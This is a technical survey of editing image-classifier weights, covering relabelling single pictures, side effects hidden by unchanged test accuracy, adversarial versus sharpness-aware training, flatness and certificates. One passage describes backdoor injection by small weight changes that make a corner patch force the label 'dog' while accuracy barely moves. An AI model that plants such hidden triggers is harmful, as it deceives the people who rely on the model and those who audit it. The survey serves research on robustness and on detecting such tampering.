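If the feature vector has norm 10 and the remainder has norm 2, the norm of the edit rises fivefold, from 0.35 to 1.77. This is a special case of the pseudoinverse formula of Evans and Tanner. They point out that the pseudoinverse can be large when the feature vectors vary strongly in some directions and hardly at all in others. They add that an editor who accepts slightly different logits can leave out the directions with the least variation and avoid much of the increase in the edit's norm.

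As more pictures are held fixed, less of the target's feature vector lies outside the span of theirs, and the weight change needed to relabel the target grows. If feature vectors pointed in random directions in a space of 512 dimensions, 256 fixed pictures would leave about half of the target's squared length outside their span and make the required change 41 per cent larger. About 492 would make it five times as large. With 512 independent feature vectors, no final-layer edit can change the target's scores while keeping all the others exactly the same, and Evans and Tanner's formula gives only the best compromise. Training sets usually contain tens of thousands of pictures, so editing a layer of this size generally cannot change the target's scores without changing some of theirs.

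Holding the logits of some pictures fixed can also make an edit shift the others more. In the toy network, an edit that makes "cat" and "dog" equal for the picture at (3, 4) needs norm 0.63 if it must also preserve the logits of the cat at (4, 2), and 0.28 otherwise. The restricted edit adds (−0.2, 0.4) to the "dog" row and subtracts the same from the "cat" row. It lowers the margin of the third cat, at (2, 3), by 1.6, while the unrestricted edit lowers it by 1.44. That margin was originally 1.2. For any picture whose logits are not held fixed, the restricted edit moves the gap by $\gamma\, z_\perp\cdot z'/\|z_\perp\|^2$. If $\gamma = 5$, $\|z\| = 10$ and the remainder $z_\perp$ has norm 2, the gap moves by 2.5 for a picture whose features extend 1 unit in the direction of $z_\perp$. Under the unrestricted edit, the features would have to extend 5 units in the direction of $z$ to produce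 the same shift.

A long and varied list avoids this problem for ordinary pictures, because their feature vectors then lie almost entirely in the span of the listed ones. The edit is larger, but it acts along the remainder, where ordinary pictures' feature vectors have hardly any component.

Most people editing a classifier don't need the other pictures' logits to stay fixed. They only need the labels to stay the same, so each logit can move within its picture's margin. A neuron with a threshold offers another way around the limit, because it can output zero for thousands of pictures even when their features span the whole space. As explained under the second view, however, this also increases the norm of the weight change.

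### Relabelling with a list of fixed pictures

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues show how the length of the list matters in practice. The researchers edited the last layer of two small convolutional networks with the same design, one trained on MNIST and the other on CIFAR-10. Each edit had to relabel some pictures on a list and keep the labels of the rest. After each edit, they measured accuracy on the full test set. The table gives the results for relabelling one picture and for relabelling sixteen.

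| Pictures on the list | MNIST, 1 picture | MNIST, 16 pictures | CIFAR-10, 1 picture | CIFAR-10, 16 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.5% | 99.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| 50 | 85.2% | 29.7% | 57.7% | 18.3% |
| 100 | 96.9% | 65.2% | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| 200 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 35.4% |
| 500 | 98.6% | 95.9% | 78.5% | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 76.4% |

Relabelling one picture while holding 999 others fixed lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. With only 49 held fixed, accuracy fell by 14.3 and 21.8 points. On a test set of 10,000 pictures, relabelling one MNIST digit therefore adds a net 1,430 errors with 49 pictures fixed, and about 80 even in the best case, with 999 fixed. Selective relabelling is clearly possible in these networks, but only when the editor has many examples of what should stay the same.

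The layer receives 200 features, so an edit could not in general keep the logits of 999 pictures exactly fixed. The edits could still work because a picture's logits can change without changing its label, as long as the same logit stays highest.

Zhao and colleagues report that the earlier method of Liu and colleagues reduced accuracy by 3.86 points on MNIST and 2.35 on CIFAR-10 at best when it relabelled one picture. One of Liu and colleagues' two approaches changes only the bias of one class, which is the least selective edit possible because it raises that class's logit by the same amount for every picture. When Zhao and colleagues allowed only biases to change, they could relabel one or two pictures but not four.

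Part of the damage in the short-list results may come from the search method rather than the geometry, because the search missed smaller edits that might have disturbed fewer pictures. On MNIST, relabelling five pictures took an edit of Euclidean norm 344 with ten pictures on the list, but 226 with twenty. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar fall in the number of changed weights as the list grew from 200 to 1,000, and suggest that fixing more labels keeps the edited network closer to the original. But adding pictures to the list cannot lower the true minimum, since any edit that satisfies the longer list also satisfies a shorter list contained in it. The search must therefore have stopped some way above the minimum, at least for the short lists. The norms are also very large for a layer of 2,010 weights and biases. For one relabelled picture and a list of ten, even the edits chosen for small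 norm changed about 1,400 of them by roughly 10 each, while trained weights are usually well below 1.

The same doubt applies to the limit that Zhao and colleagues found on the number of relabelled pictures. The limit comes from one method applied to one layer of two small networks. When they tried to relabel fewer than ten pictures at once, nearly all attempts succeeded. When they tried more, about ten still succeeded and the rest kept their labels. They read this as the network's tolerance for hidden errors. But a final layer with 200 features can give any labels to 50 pictures with independent feature vectors, so linear algebra alone would not impose a limit of ten on a list that short.

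### The smallest edit can have large side effects

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues removed the doubt about the search in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (2020) by computing provably minimal edits. They built on verification software, which proves whether any input to a network can produce a stated kind of output, but they fixed the input and treated the weight changes in one layer as the unknowns. When that layer is the output layer and the size of an edit is measured by the largest change to any single weight, the problem becomes a linear programme that standard software solves exactly.

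Goldberger and colleagues trained a network with 150 hidden neurons on MNIST and on 100 unusual pictures with set labels. Owners use such pictures as watermarks, to recognise a copy of their network by its odd answers. For each watermark separately, they then found the smallest edit to the output layer that changed its label. They did not require any other picture to keep its label.

| Measure of size that the edit minimises | Mean accuracy after the edit | Range over 100 watermarks |
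|---|---|---|
| No edit | 97% | – |
| Largest change to any weight | 87% | 86–88% |
| Sum of all changes | 94% | 56–97% |

The choice of measure explains much of the difference. The edit that keeps the largest weight change as small as possible moves all the relevant weights by the same amount. The gap between the two classes then shifts in proportion to the sum of a picture's features, largely regardless of which features contribute, so the shift is similar for almost every picture. The weights of the other eight classes can also change by the same amount without increasing the measured size of the edit. In the paper's plotted example, nearly all of the 1,500 weights had changed, so some of the damage may have been unnecessary.

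Minimising the sum of the changes has the opposite effect. The best edit puts the whole change into the watermark's strongest feature, and in the plotted example it changed a single weight by about 35. The edit doesn't affect pictures that lack this feature, but if many digits share it, accuracy falls sharply, to 56 per cent in the worst case, so changing one weight can do more harm than changing a thousand.

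The paper did not test the Euclidean norm, under which the minimal edit lies along the feature vector. Its results still show that making an edit as small as possible does not by itself limit its effect to one picture. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) extended the approach to changes in several layers.

### Edits that are meant to spread

Most recent work on editing classifiers aims to correct mistakes, so it is useful if an edit also relabels some related inputs. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, judge an edit by three criteria. Reliability means that the edited network gives the right label to the picture used for the edit. Generalisation means that it also corrects neighbouring pictures, which they define as pictures similar in meaning, such as those in the same category. Locality means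 that its behaviour on all other pictures stays the same.

To relabel a single picture, an edit must reliably change that picture's label (reliability) and leave the labels of all others unchanged, including its nearest neighbours (locality). But an edit spreads to pictures whose gradients overlap with those of the edited picture. This spread is a side effect when only one picture should change, but it counts as generalisation when similar pictures should change too. The pictures it reaches need not be the ones a person would call similar, so an edit can score well on both generalisation and locality only where the two kinds of similarity agree.

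Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and alternate between attention layers, which pass information between patches, and feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately. Yang and colleagues took 100 pictures of volleyballs that such a network had labelled "basketball" and corrected them one at a time, retraining three consecutive layers of one type. Feed-forward layers 8 to 10, out of 12, gave the best balance of generalisation and locality, while editing attention layers harmed locality. Zhao and colleagues had chosen the last layer because their goal was to change the fewest weights. The volleyball test covers only one confusion in one network, but like the calculation above, it suggests that editing a hidden layer can be more selective than editing the end of the network.

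Yang and colleagues then trained a second network to choose, for each mistake, which weights in these layers to retrain. They trained it on artificial mistakes, made by pasting a patch of one picture onto another, and penalised it for choosing many weights. Raising a threshold selects fewer weights and favours locality over generalisation. The method does not need a list of pictures whose predictions must stay the same, which is useful when the original training data are unavailable. However, the watermark experiment shows that changing few weights does not guarantee that few predictions will change. Yang and colleagues still report a better balance between locality and generalisation than earlier methods on pictures of under-represented kinds and on AI-generated pictures.

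A fix may also carry over to fewer inputs than intended. Goldberger and colleagues tried to repair an aircraft collision-avoidance network that broke a rule about when to advise a turn. Each time they corrected the known violations with a minimal edit, the verification software found another some distance from them. They stopped after several days, while checking the third edit.

*Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) changes how a network treats a whole class. It represents each class by a vector that captures how the network adapted to that class during training, and edits the network by adding and subtracting these vectors. The paper argues that vision transformers are harder to correct from a few pictures than convolutional networks because they need much more training. Some of its edits use a single sample and fewer than 1,500 adjustable parameters. The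 method is suitable for changing how the network labels every picture of a class, but not for relabelling only one.

*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the newest work, sets a similar goal for a language model. The language model receives a trained classifier and a few labelled pictures, and must edit the weights so that the classifier stops confusing one class with another. Half of the assessment is the share of unseen confused pictures that the classifier now labels correctly, and the other half is the share of its correct predictions on other unseen pictures that remain correct. An edit that relabelled only the supplied pictures would do badly on the first half, and the instructions discourage such memorisation.

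### What unchanged test accuracy shows

An edit can change many labels while barely changing test accuracy, which researchers often cite as evidence that the edit left everything else alone. If an edit makes 100 correct predictions wrong and corrects 100 others, accuracy stays the same although 200 labels have changed. Pictures that the network already got wrong can also switch from one wrong label to another without affecting accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Zhao and colleagues got about 2,050 test pictures wrong before it was edited. A fall of 1.0 point in its accuracy therefore means that at least 100 labels changed, and the true number could be much higher.

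Average accuracy also doesn't show which classes the errors are in. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures in each class. If all 100 new errors were in the relabelled picture's class, where the risk is greatest according to the overlap formula, accuracy would fall by 10 percentage points for that class but only 1 point overall.

Counting changed predictions one by one prevents changes from cancelling out, and the 2026 editing task partly does this by tracking the correct predictions that stay correct. But the test set is only a sample, so it can still miss changes. If none of 10,000 test predictions changes, we can be 95 per cent confident that the edit affects fewer than about 3 in 10,000 pictures of the same kind. Among a million such pictures, up to about 300 could still change label. A handful of near-duplicates of the target could all change label without appearing in the test set.

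A more serious gap is that an accuracy test can miss label changes on pictures unlike those in the test set. In one run, Goldberger and colleagues set out to change the labels of five watermarks, but the edit changed the labels of 80 of the 100 watermarks. Accuracy on ordinary digits did not fall significantly. The test missed the 75 unintended changes because watermarks look nothing like digits.

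Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, deliberately produced the same kind of gap. They looked for weights close to those of a trained CIFAR-10 network that would label any picture "dog" if a small patch in one corner was blank, and would otherwise keep the original predictions. For a ResNet with 56 layers, they found such weights at a distance of 5.65 per cent of the original weights' norm. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by 1.3 points, from 93.27 to 91.95 per cent, while 99.92 per cent of the pictures with the patch were labelled "dog". Nearly every picture in the test set therefore has a close variant whose label the edit controls.

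Garg and colleagues also limited how far each weight in a 20-layer ResNet could move. With a limit of 0.002, accuracy fell by 4.7 points and the patch worked on only 18 per cent of pictures. With a limit of 0.02, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points and the patch worked almost always. The larger weight change had less effect on ordinary pictures, as one would expect if part of the change served to preserve their predictions. A small norm therefore does not guarantee few side effects, and neither does a steady accuracy score. Comparing individual predictions before and after the edit would give stronger evidence, using a sample chosen to include the target's nearest neighbours and unusual kinds of pictures.

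## Whether robustness to changed images brings robustness to changed weights

If adversarial examples and relabelling depend on the same sensitivity, training that protects a network against altered pictures should also protect it against altered weights, and vice versa. The gradient inequality supports only the inference from weights to pictures. In a network with a dense first layer, low sensitivity to that layer's weights limits sensitivity to the picture, but not the reverse.

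A network can be robust to changed images without being robust to changed weights. Suppose two networks give an image the same margin and a feature vector of the same length, but altering the image moves the features a tenth as far in the first network as in the second. The first network is much harder to fool with an altered image, yet a final-layer change of the same size is enough to relabel the original image in both.

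Most of the experiments ask whether training against weight changes helps with pictures. Few bear on the opposite question.

### Training on worst-case pictures

Adversarial training replaces each training picture with an altered version that raises the loss as much as possible, then trains the network to label that version correctly. Its goal is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell(\theta;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i),$$

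where $\ell$ is the loss, $x_i$ a training picture with label $y_i$, $\delta_i$ a change to that picture and $\epsilon$ the limit on its size. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training.

No formula gives the inner maximum, so the training program approximates it. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that passes the limit. After about ten of these steps, it takes one ordinary training step on the altered picture. According to *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), the ten-step version takes ten times as much computation as standard training.

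In the usual test on CIFAR-10, an attack can change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks.

In 2026 robust accuracy is still far below ordinary accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists several entries from a March 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard. One large residual network, a WideResNet-70-16, labelled 88.7 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 66.1 per cent under attack. For a smaller network, the figures were 93.7 and 63.9 per cent. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a still larger network first, a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues, so the best score is higher than these. The leaderboard seems to have gained few entries lately. When *VanillaBench* (2026)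 collected 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from it, the newest dated from 2024.

Smaller networks do worse. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that recent defences for a WideResNet-34-10 kept between 48 and 62 per cent accuracy, depending on the attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 47.0 per cent accuracy for an adversarially trained PreActResNet-18, a small residual network, and 11.5 per cent when the limit on the image change was four times as large. Adversarial training therefore gives only partial protection even against the changes it targets.

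### Training against worst-case weights

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves the pictures alone and alters the weights. Its goal, leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta+v;\,x_i,\,y_i),$$

where $v$ is a change to the weights and $\rho$ the limit on its length. At each training step, the program computes the gradient of the average loss on a batch and moves the weights a distance $\rho$ along it, to a point where the loss is higher. It computes the gradient again at that point, returns to the original weights and uses the second gradient to update them. To first order, the inner maximum is the average loss plus $\rho$ times the norm of its gradient, so the method penalises steep slopes. Its original purpose was better accuracy on new pictures.

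Adversarial training finds a separate worst-case change for each picture, whereas sharpness-aware minimisation looks for one weight change that raises the average loss of the whole batch. If the pictures' gradients cancel in the average, as in Opazo's counterexample, the second method penalises nothing to first order, even though a small weight change could sharply raise the loss on one of the pictures. A network can therefore keep its overall accuracy under small weight changes and still be easy to relabel on one particular picture.

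### How much protection carries over to pictures

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training on unaltered pictures with sharpness-aware minimisation protects a network against adversarial examples. The table gives their results for a PreActResNet-18 attacked with AutoAttack, which could change each picture by a Euclidean distance of at most 32/255. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, that is about half a step per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255.

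| Training method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient training | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| Sharpness-aware, $\rho = 0.1$ | 95.4% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 19.6% |
| Sharpness-aware, $\rho = 0.4$ | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 per pixel value | 84.5% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean limit 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

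Training against weight changes also made networks more robust to changed images, without lowering their ordinary accuracy. The gradient inequality predicts a benefit in this direction. But the benefit was much smaller than that of adversarial training and was measured against a weak attack. Zhang and colleagues did not test these networks at the standard limit of 8/255. In their comparison of architectures, the gain was 11.9 points for the PreActResNet-18 and 2.4 for a WideResNet.

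The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. The paper's introduction compares the 25.4 per cent on CIFAR-100 with 3.4 per cent for Adam, a popular training algorithm, but standard gradient training reached 11.4 per cent.

Even very mild adversarial training, with a Euclidean limit of 16/255 (half the size of the attack), reached 57.9 per cent accuracy on attacked CIFAR-100 pictures, more than twice the best figure for sharpness-aware minimisation in the table. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 2.2 points, to 74.3 per cent.

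Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Each input has one strong feature, which agrees with the correct class with probability $p$ and which a small change cannot reverse. It also has $n$ weak features, each shifted only slightly towards the correct class, by an amount $\eta$. A small change to the input can cancel that shift. A linear classifier is more robust if it relies more on the strong feature, so they calculate the strong feature's weight divided by the sum of the weak features' weights. Under standard training this ratio is

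$$R = \frac{\ln p - \ln(1-p)}{2n\eta}.$$

Adversarial training with limit $\epsilon$ multiplies the classifier's relative reliance on the strong feature by $\eta/(\eta-\epsilon)$. Sharpness-aware minimisation multiplies it by about $1+\tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon^2$ when $\epsilon$ is small. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, adversarial training doubles this reliance, while sharpness-aware minimisation raises it by less than 0.2 per cent. The two limits are not directly comparable, because one applies to features and the other to weights. But sharpness-aware minimisation would need a limit of about 1.2 to double the reliance, which is too large for the approximation to hold. In the model, both methods make the classifier rely more on the strong feature, but sharpness-aware minimisation has only a weak effect.

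### Changing pictures and weights together

Adversarial training has a problem of its own, called robust overfitting. Robust accuracy keeps rising on the training pictures while it falls on new ones. In one run that Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) describe in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, a PreActResNet-18 reached 84 per cent robust accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training pictures and 43 per cent on test pictures. They noticed that the gap grew as the loss on altered pictures became sharper in the weights, and they proposed training against both kinds of change at once:

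$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{v}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell(\theta+v;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

For each batch, the program first alters the images as in adversarial training. It then moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on those altered images. It limits the change in each layer to a small fraction of the layer's norm, which avoids the rescaling problem. It then computes the training gradient at the changed weights, undoes the change and updates the original weights. The extra step adds about 8 per cent to the training time.

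Adversarial weight perturbation raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.8 to 55.4 per cent at the best point in training, and from 44.4 to 54.7 per cent at the end. Most of the larger gain came from preventing the decline in robust accuracy late in training. Adding the method to five existing forms of adversarial training raised the accuracy of WideResNets under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 3.1 points.

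Resistance to weight changes and resistance to image changes are different properties, since increasing one does not always increase the other. When Wu and colleagues allowed weight changes of up to 2 per cent of each layer's norm, the loss was the flattest of all, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. Stopping adversarial training early also gave a flatter loss than several other methods, but not the highest robust accuracy.

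Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, found the same pattern over a wider range. They trained PreActResNet-18 networks with weight changes from an eighth of a reference size to eight times that size. Small changes somewhat improved accuracy on altered pictures, and large ones reduced it markedly. They conclude that the two kinds of robustness "are not mutually beneficial", because a network has to give up some resistance to altered pictures to withstand large weight changes. The experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because it measured accuracy on altered pictures but not resistance to weight changes. Large weight changes might instead have reduced accuracy by making training harder.

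To fix this, they perturbed the weights using only altered images on which the network's loss was already low. This raised the PreActResNet-18's best robust accuracy from 55.5 to 58.6 per cent. On a WideResNet, their method beat Wu and colleagues' by 4.3 points against the usual iterative attack but by only 0.8 against another, so part of the gain may reflect the choice of attack.

Wu and colleagues also found that a network that had gone through ordinary adversarial training, which uses worst-case pictures, was still much more sensitive to aimed weight changes than to random ones. Random changes raised the loss on altered pictures noticeably only when they were about as large as the weights. An aimed change of 0.5 per cent raised it far more.

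### Sensitivity to weights in adversarially trained networks

Stutz, Hein and Schiele later examined this gap more closely in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. They trained many ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different additions to adversarial training, then changed the weights and measured how much the robust loss, the average loss on adversarially altered pictures, went up. They allowed random weight changes of up to half of each layer's norm, but limited aimed changes to 0.075 per cent of it. They optimised each aimed change together with the changes to a batch of pictures.

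| Addition to adversarial training | Error under attack | Rise in robust loss, random change | Rise in robust loss, aimed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Limit on the size of each weight | 56.5% | 0.41 | 4.57 |
| Random errors in the training labels | 56.2% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Automatically chosen picture distortions | 54.0% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
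| Extra unlabelled pictures | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

Adversarial training did not make the network with no addition insensitive to its weights. An aimed change to them raised the loss by 6.48, five times as much as a random change more than 600 times its size. A classifier that spreads its confidence evenly over ten classes has a loss of 2.3, so a rise of 6.48 means that many of the altered pictures received confidently wrong labels.

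The networks that did better under attack were usually flatter. Across all the networks, robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with its rise under random weight changes, but only 0.54 with its rise under aimed ones. The second relation is loose enough that three networks in the table with similar errors (56.5, 54.3 and 54.0 per cent) have rises of 4.57, 2.68 and 0.69 under aimed changes. Surprisingly, distorting the training pictures protected the network against aimed weight changes better than training against such changes did. Some of the differences are noise, since retraining the network with no addition lowered its figure from about 6.5 to 5.1.

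Both quantities in these correlations are based on the loss on altered pictures. Relabelling concerns unaltered pictures, for which the link is much weaker. Robust loss had a correlation of only 0.27 with the rise in ordinary loss under random weight changes, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. For aimed weight changes, Stutz and colleagues report no clear relationship across networks, although many of the more robust ones were also flatter by this measure. They used some form of adversarial training for all their networks, so the comparison can't show how such networks differ from ordinary ones.

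### How confidence makes a network look flat

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, explain why a flat loss can be a poor sign of robustness. They study relative sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the final layer's weights multiplied by the squared norm of those weights. For a single picture and the usual cross-entropy loss, they derive the formula

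$$\kappa = \|W\|^2\,\|z\|^2\,\sum_j p_j(1-p_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $j$. The sum is close to zero whenever the network is nearly certain of one class, whether or not that class is correct. In ReLU networks without attention layers, the earlier layers inherit their curvature from the last, so a very confident network looks flat throughout.

In the toy network from the first section, scaling up the final layer makes the network far flatter but no harder to relabel. The cat picture at (3, 4) has logits of 5, 3 and 1, and its relative sharpness is about 28. Multiplying the final layer's weights by ten changes the logits to 50, 30 and 10 and reduces relative sharpness to about 0.00005. But every picture keeps its label, and the smallest feature change that makes the "cat" and "dog" logits equal still has norm 1.58. The smallest relabelling change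 to the final layer is still 13 per cent of the layer's norm, and the changes needed in earlier layers are the same as before.

Walter and colleagues used the same rescaling to control sharpness in trained networks, multiplying the final layer of a ResNet-18 by factors from 0.25 to 50. They then tracked the loss as an attack gradually altered each picture. With a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant for much of the attack and then rose sharply. The loss was flat around a picture, but the flat region was too narrow to prevent the label from changing.

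They also measured relative sharpness during a standard attack with a limit of 8/255. Sharpness rose, peaked where the label changed, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept increasing. The altered pictures ended up in a flat region where the network was confidently wrong. In the toy network, moving the features from (3, 4) to the boundary at (1.5, 4.5) raises relative sharpness from 28 to 53. Moving them the same distance again, to (0, 5), where the label is "dog", lowers it to 25.

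Their theory does give flatness a limited protective role. Suppose the features have norm at least $r$ and move by at most $L$ times the size of an image change, the network has $k$ classes and $m$ features, and the picture is at a minimum of its loss. An image change of size $\delta$ then raises the loss by at most

$$\frac{\delta^2L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa+\frac{\delta^3kmL^6}{24r^3}.$$

Lower sharpness shrinks the first term but not the second, so even a perfectly flat network gets only a limited guarantee. The formula also holds only if the gradient of the loss on that picture is zero, which may not be true even when the average loss is at a minimum.

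Greater confidence can't explain all of the benefit that Zhang and colleagues found. Scaling up the logits leaves every label unchanged, so it can't increase the number of attacked images that are classified correctly. Sharpness-aware minimisation must have changed something else, perhaps the features the network relies on. But low sharpness alone doesn't show whether a network has become more robust to attacked images or only more confident.

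### What a certificate can guarantee

A certificate is a proof that no weight change within a stated limit can relabel a given picture. Failing to find such a change is much weaker evidence that none exists, since a better search might find one.

If every final-layer weight may move by at most $\epsilon$, the gap between two logits can shrink by at most $2\epsilon\|z\|_1$, where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the features' absolute values. In the toy network, the cat picture's features add up to 7 and "cat" leads "dog" by 2, so the label can't change if every final-layer weight moves by less than $2/14$, or about 0.14. In the earlier example with 512 features, a feature vector of norm 10 and a margin of 5, the bound guarantees the same label if every weight moves by less than 0.011.

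Weng and colleagues studied certificates for this kind of limit in 2020. Tsai and colleagues analysed the margin between each pair of classes and designed a training loss based on their theory. Treating pairs separately is useful when the concern is one particular wrong label. In the toy network, "fox" trails "cat" by 4, so the certificate against "fox" holds for changes of up to 0.29 per weight. A change of 0.2 per weight could change the label from "cat" to "dog" but not to "fox".

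Certificates can also limit side effects. If an edit stays within the certified limits of a thousand other pictures, they all keep their labels. But in deep networks these limits, like the margin-Lipschitz bound of Evans and Tanner, can be far too conservative to be useful.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies compared how far the weights of adversarially trained and ordinarily trained classifiers must move to relabel one unaltered picture. The closest results, from Wu and colleagues and from Stutz and colleagues, are for average loss on altered pictures and include no ordinarily trained network for comparison.

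A direct test would be to train the same architecture several times with adversarial training and several times without it. For each test picture that both networks label correctly, the test would find the smallest weight change, relative to each layer's norm, that produces the runner-up label, and the smallest that produces a chosen label. The ratio of margin to gradient gives a first estimate of these sizes. A search could then confirm that a change of about that size works, and a certificate could rule out much smaller ones. Measuring the margin and the gradient separately would also matter, because adversarial training might reduce both and leave their ratio unchanged.

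The test would also record the smallest image change that relabels each picture. Suppose adversarial training raised that figure from 1 to 8 per cent of the picture's norm. If fragility to image changes and fragility to weight changes are the same property, the smallest weight change that relabels the picture should grow by a similar factor. If it barely changed, adversarial training would have made the classifier more robust to changed images but not to changed weights, which the gradient inequality allows.

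## Whether larger networks are easier to relabel, by design or by accident

A larger network has more weights for an editor to change, but each weight may have less influence on the logits. In a two-layer network, for example, the balance between these effects depends on how the output is scaled.

### Two ways of scaling the output

Suppose a network has $n$ neurons with weight vectors $w_i$, and the gap between the logits of two classes is

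$$f(x) = a_n\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

Here $\sigma$ is ReLU, each $v_i$ is fixed at 1 or −1, and $a_n$ is a factor that depends only on the number of neurons. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $w_i$ is $a_n v_i x$ if the neuron is active and zero if it is not. With random weights, about half the neurons are active for a given picture, so the whole gradient has norm $a_n\sqrt{n/2}\,\|x\|$. To first order, relabelling a picture with margin $\gamma$ takes a weight change of norm

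$$\|\Delta\| \approx \frac{\gamma}{a_n\|x\|}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

If $a_n = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the required weight change has the same norm at every width. The norm of all the weights grows as $\sqrt{n}$, so the relative change shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If $a_n = 1/n$, the norm of the required change also grows as $\sqrt{n}$, so the relative change stays constant. The table gives figures for a picture of norm 10 with a margin of 0.5, when each neuron's weight vector has norm 1.

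| Neurons | Norm of all weights | Change needed, factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Change needed, factor $1/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.07 (0.7%) | 0.7 (7%) |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.07 (0.07%) | 7 (7%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.07 (0.007%) | 71 (7%) |

The edit also moves each neuron's weighted sum $w_i\cdot x$ by different amounts in the two cases. If the picture has 100 input values, a typical sum is about 1 in size. With the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ and 10,000 neurons, the edit moves each active neuron's sum by only 0.01, so hardly any neurons switch off and the linear estimate is accurate. With the factor $1/n$, the edit moves each sum by about 1 at any width. Many neurons then switch off, so the 7 per cent figure is rough, but it doesn't fall as the network widens.

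Width does not make the edit more selective in either case. He and Su's formula implies that two inputs at a given angle share the same fraction of active neurons in a narrow random network as in a wide one.

### Lazy training and feature learning

Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that infinitely wide networks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ scaling train like the linearised networks described under the first view. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), Chizat, Oyallon and Bach called this behaviour lazy training because the network fits its data while its weights hardly move.

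They argued that scale causes laziness, not the number of weights as such. If a model's output starts at zero, multiplying that output by a large factor $\alpha$ makes training lazy, and the distance the weights travel in a fixed training time shrinks as $1/\alpha$. For two-layer networks with suitable random weights, width $n$ and output scaled by a factor $a_n$, they proved that training becomes lazy as $n$ increases whenever $n a_n$ grows without limit. Setting $a_n = 1/\sqrt{n}$ meets this condition. With $a_n = 1/n$, the product stays at 1, and each neuron's response can keep changing during training, so the network learns new features.

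Practical image classifiers seem to be closer to the second case. When Chizat and colleagues pushed standard convolutional networks into the lazy regime, accuracy fell to no better than that of some classical linear methods. We therefore can't safely infer from lazy networks that the relative weight change needed to relabel an input keeps shrinking as classifiers grow. The calculation above also assumes that the margin stays the same as the network grows.

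### The law of robustness

The opposing argument is that size allows a network to be smoother. A function with few parameters may have to change steeply to fit all its training examples, while one with more parameters can fit them with gentler slopes. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, made this precise. Take $N$ training examples with $d$ input values each, and a family of functions with $p$ parameters. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, the part of the labels' variation that the inputs cannot predict. With high probability, every function in the family whose average squared training error is at least $\epsilon$ below $\sigma^2$ has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

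$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{p}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The Lipschitz constant here is with respect to the input. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves this lower limit. Roughly $N$ parameters are enough to fit the examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about $Nd$.

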